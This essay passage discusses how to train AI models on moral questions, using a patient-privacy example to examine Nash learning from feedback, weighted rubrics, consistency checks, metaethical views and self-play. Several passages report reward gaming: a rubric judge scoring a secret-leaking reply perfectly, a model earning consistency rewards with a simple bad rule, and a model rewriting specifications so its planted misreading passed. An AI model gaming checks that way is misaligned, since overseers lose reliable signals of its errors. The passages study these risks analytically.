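This fails when preferences go in a circle. Suppose the assistant could tell Tom's sister everything (A), refuse to discuss him (B), or ask Tom to tell her himself (C). A third of raters rank these A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

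Nash learning from human feedback replaces the scores with a contest. A preference model learns to predict which of two answers people would choose, and the language model plays against a version of itself, with the preferred answer winning. The aim is the strategy π that solves

max over π of min over π′ of [ P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ) ]

P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer from π to one from a rival strategy π′. The other terms pull both players towards a reference model, μ, much as Diplodocus's training pulled it towards human play. Without those terms, people would prefer the solution's answers to any rival's at least half the time, because the game is two-player and zero-sum.

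In the example, the solution is to choose A, B and C a third of the time each. Against a rival that always tells the sister everything, this mix wins 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/2 of comparisons. It is a reasonable way to balance the raters' preferences but an odd answer to the moral question, because whether Tom keeps his privacy depends on chance.

Nash learning can produce better answers than any person would write, because people only have to compare answers and the model isn't limited to matching a set of examples, as it is in SPIN. If people preferred the model's replies to those of the best human counsellors 80% of the time, the model would be superhuman at writing replies that people prefer. But the training doesn't change raters' preferences. If most raters underestimate the danger of stopping a blood thinner, they may prefer replies that reassure Tom's sister, and the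 model will learn to reassure her.

### Written rubrics

Another option is to write down what a good answer should do. A model judge marks each criterion, and the reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. For Tom's case, a rubric might give 4 points for not revealing what he said, 3 for encouraging his sister to talk to him, and 3 for explaining when to call an ambulance.

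One reply might be, "I can't discuss what Tom tells me, but do call him, and here are the signs of a stroke." Another might be, "I can't discuss what Tom tells me, but ask him today whether he's still taking his tablets, and here are the signs of a stroke." A literal-minded judge would give both replies 10 out of 10, although the second gives the secret away. The rubric's author could add a penalty for hints, but would first have to anticipate the problem.

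The weights cause a different problem, because the author settles the moral question by choosing them. Suppose the author adds 5 points for making sure that someone who can help knows about the danger. A reply that tells the sister everything would lose 4 points and gain 5, so it would beat a reply that keeps the secret. If the weights were swapped, it would lose. The rubric makes the scoring consistent, and training against it can make a model much better at meeting the criteria, but neither tests whether getting help should outweigh keeping the secret.

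Rubrics are still useful for the parts of an answer that experts can specify, such as correctly describing the signs of a stroke. They are least useful where the criteria conflict, which is where most of the moral difficulty is.

### Catching mistakes without an answer key

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed in 2023 that people could find errors in superhuman models by checking whether the models' answers are consistent. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. They also found an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record, which people can recognize as an error without knowing the right bail decision.

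The same approach works for forecasts. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen have to add up to 100%, so a model that gives 70% to both has made a mistake. *OpenForecaster* tested several rules of this kind on predictions for 2025 to 2028. Training on outcomes reduced overall violations by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, but violations of the 100% rule got 46% and 37% worse on the same measures. So a model can become more accurate overall while following this basic rule less well.

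In Tom's case, a developer could change his name, or swap the sister for a brother, and see whether the answer changes. An assistant that would tell the sister about a 5% risk but not an otherwise identical 10% risk has probably also made an error. Swapping the sister for an estranged father is harder to interpret, because the consistency check then requires a value judgment about whether that difference should matter.

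Consistency is also easy to achieve without being right. An assistant that always tells relatives everything and one that never tells them anything would both pass all of these tests, but they can't both be right. Using consistency as a training reward would be risky, because a model could earn the full reward by adopting a simple, bad rule, much as Pu and colleagues' solver did.

### What would make a moral answer correct?

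Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a model could discover that people are wrong about a moral question, much as it could discover that a mathematical conjecture is false. Some realists identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about what makes a life go well, so they would accept evidence about people's health and happiness. Others think no measurement could settle a moral question and rely on intuition and argument. On either view, the moral facts would be a perfect verifier, but developers have no agreed way to consult them during training.

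Constructivists think that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce. The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society without knowing their place in it. In Tom's case, the question might be which rule people would accept without knowing whether they would be the patient or the sister. This view is the most favourable to self-play, because copies of a model could act out the procedure millions of times. But the copies would rely on the model's own beliefs about what patients and sisters care about, and constructivists disagree about which procedure is right.

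Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. On some definitions, constructivists are anti-realists too. Expressivists think "the assistant should tell her" mainly expresses an attitude. Error theorists think it is meant to describe a moral fact, but that no such facts exist, so nothing could verify it. An anti-realist can still check whether someone's values conflict or depend on false beliefs. On this view, a superhuman moral adviser would be one that is better than any person at working out what people's own values imply.

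A developer who chooses a verifier for moral self-play is taking a side on moral realism, perhaps without meaning to. If a model matched everyone's considered judgments perfectly, many anti-realists would say it had no moral errors left to correct, while a realist would say those shared judgments could themselves be wrong.

### Two procedures for working out what to value

In reflective equilibrium, a method Rawls developed for ethics, a person starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases, then revises both until they fit together. For example, they might judge that the assistant should keep Tom's secret but also accept the principle that it should tell relatives whenever this could prevent serious harm. These conflict, so they might limit the principle to patients who can't make their own decisions. A new case, in which the patient is a capable 16-year-old, might then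 require another revision.

The search for reflective equilibrium could work as asymmetric self-play. One copy of a model would look for cases where the current principles and judgments conflict, and another would revise those principles and judgments until the first copy can't find any more conflicts. But the verifier would check only coherence. Someone who started out valuing privacy above almost everything could reach a different equilibrium from someone who started with health, and the procedure gives no way to choose between them.

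Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. The proposal is meant to avoid locking in today's mistakes without requiring programmers to choose the right values.

What people would want after becoming much wiser is a possible target for training, but nobody can check a model's predictions of it, because those people don't exist. A developer can check shorter-range predictions, such as how people's views change after a week of learning and discussion. But a model that was accurate over a week and wrong about the longer extrapolation would get the same training score as one that was right about both.

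### Moral progress or entrenchment?

The best argument for moral self-play is that it can be useful without a complete verifier. Many moral mistakes depend on factual errors, which forecasts can expose, or on conflicts that people haven't noticed. Finding such conflicts has contributed to moral progress before, as in 1852, when Frederick Douglass contrasted the principles of the American Declaration of Independence with the practice of slavery. A model that could search millions of cases might find conflicts in today's values that no philosopher has noticed.

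People could then decide which conflicts were real and how to resolve them, after hearing equally skilled arguments on each side, as in debate. If they kept their new view months later, after learning more, that would be some evidence that the model had found something better than a clever trick. Developers could also start several models with different moral views and see whether they reached the same conclusions. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, because the models would probably have learned from much the same text and might share mistakes, as Kohli's judges did.

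But finding a conflict doesn't settle which belief should change. Four years before Douglass's speech, Senator John C. Calhoun, who defended slavery, removed the same conflict by rejecting the idea that all men are created equal. A self-play system that rewards coherence would reward either solution equally, and which one it reached would probably depend on its starting values.

An experiment with code shows how this could happen even with a seemingly objective check. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small model to misread "at most 7" as "less than 7". In self-play, the model wrote a specification and a matching program, and running the program produced the answer key. A program counting how many of 3, 5, 7 and 9 are at most 7 would return 2 instead of 3, because it contained the misreading even though the computer ran it correctly.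 After three rounds of training on such keys, the model gave the right answer on no more than 3% of the samples that tested the misreading.

When a model without the misreading wrote the programs for the answer key, that share rose to between 23% and 58% over three rounds, and to 88% in a run that continued for six. But an outside key did not always correct a mistake. Chauhan and colleagues had also taught the model to count positions in a list from zero, and it did so almost every time, so it seldom produced a right answer to reinforce. The system trained only on problems that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts, and in one six-round run the mistake barely changed. A moral conviction could survive in the same way if the model's answers never depart from it.

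The correction also introduced a new error. The corrected model sometimes counted the 9 when asked how many of 3, 5 and 9 are at most 7. It had almost never written practice problems in which the limit was missing from the list. When Chauhan and colleagues asked the original misreading model for such problems, it wrote none in the 2,061 tasks they could check. It often changed the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count", which made its misreading correct. Similarly, if a developer asked a model that overvalued privacy for a case in which it should break a confidence, the model might write one in which Tom had already given permission.

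This is only an analogy, since the experiment involved one small model and mistakes the researchers had planted. But it suggests that entrenchment is the more likely result when a model supplies its own moral cases and verdicts. Chauhan and colleagues could correct the model because they had another one that they knew didn't share its mistake. To choose such a model for a moral question, a developer would already need to know which answer was right.
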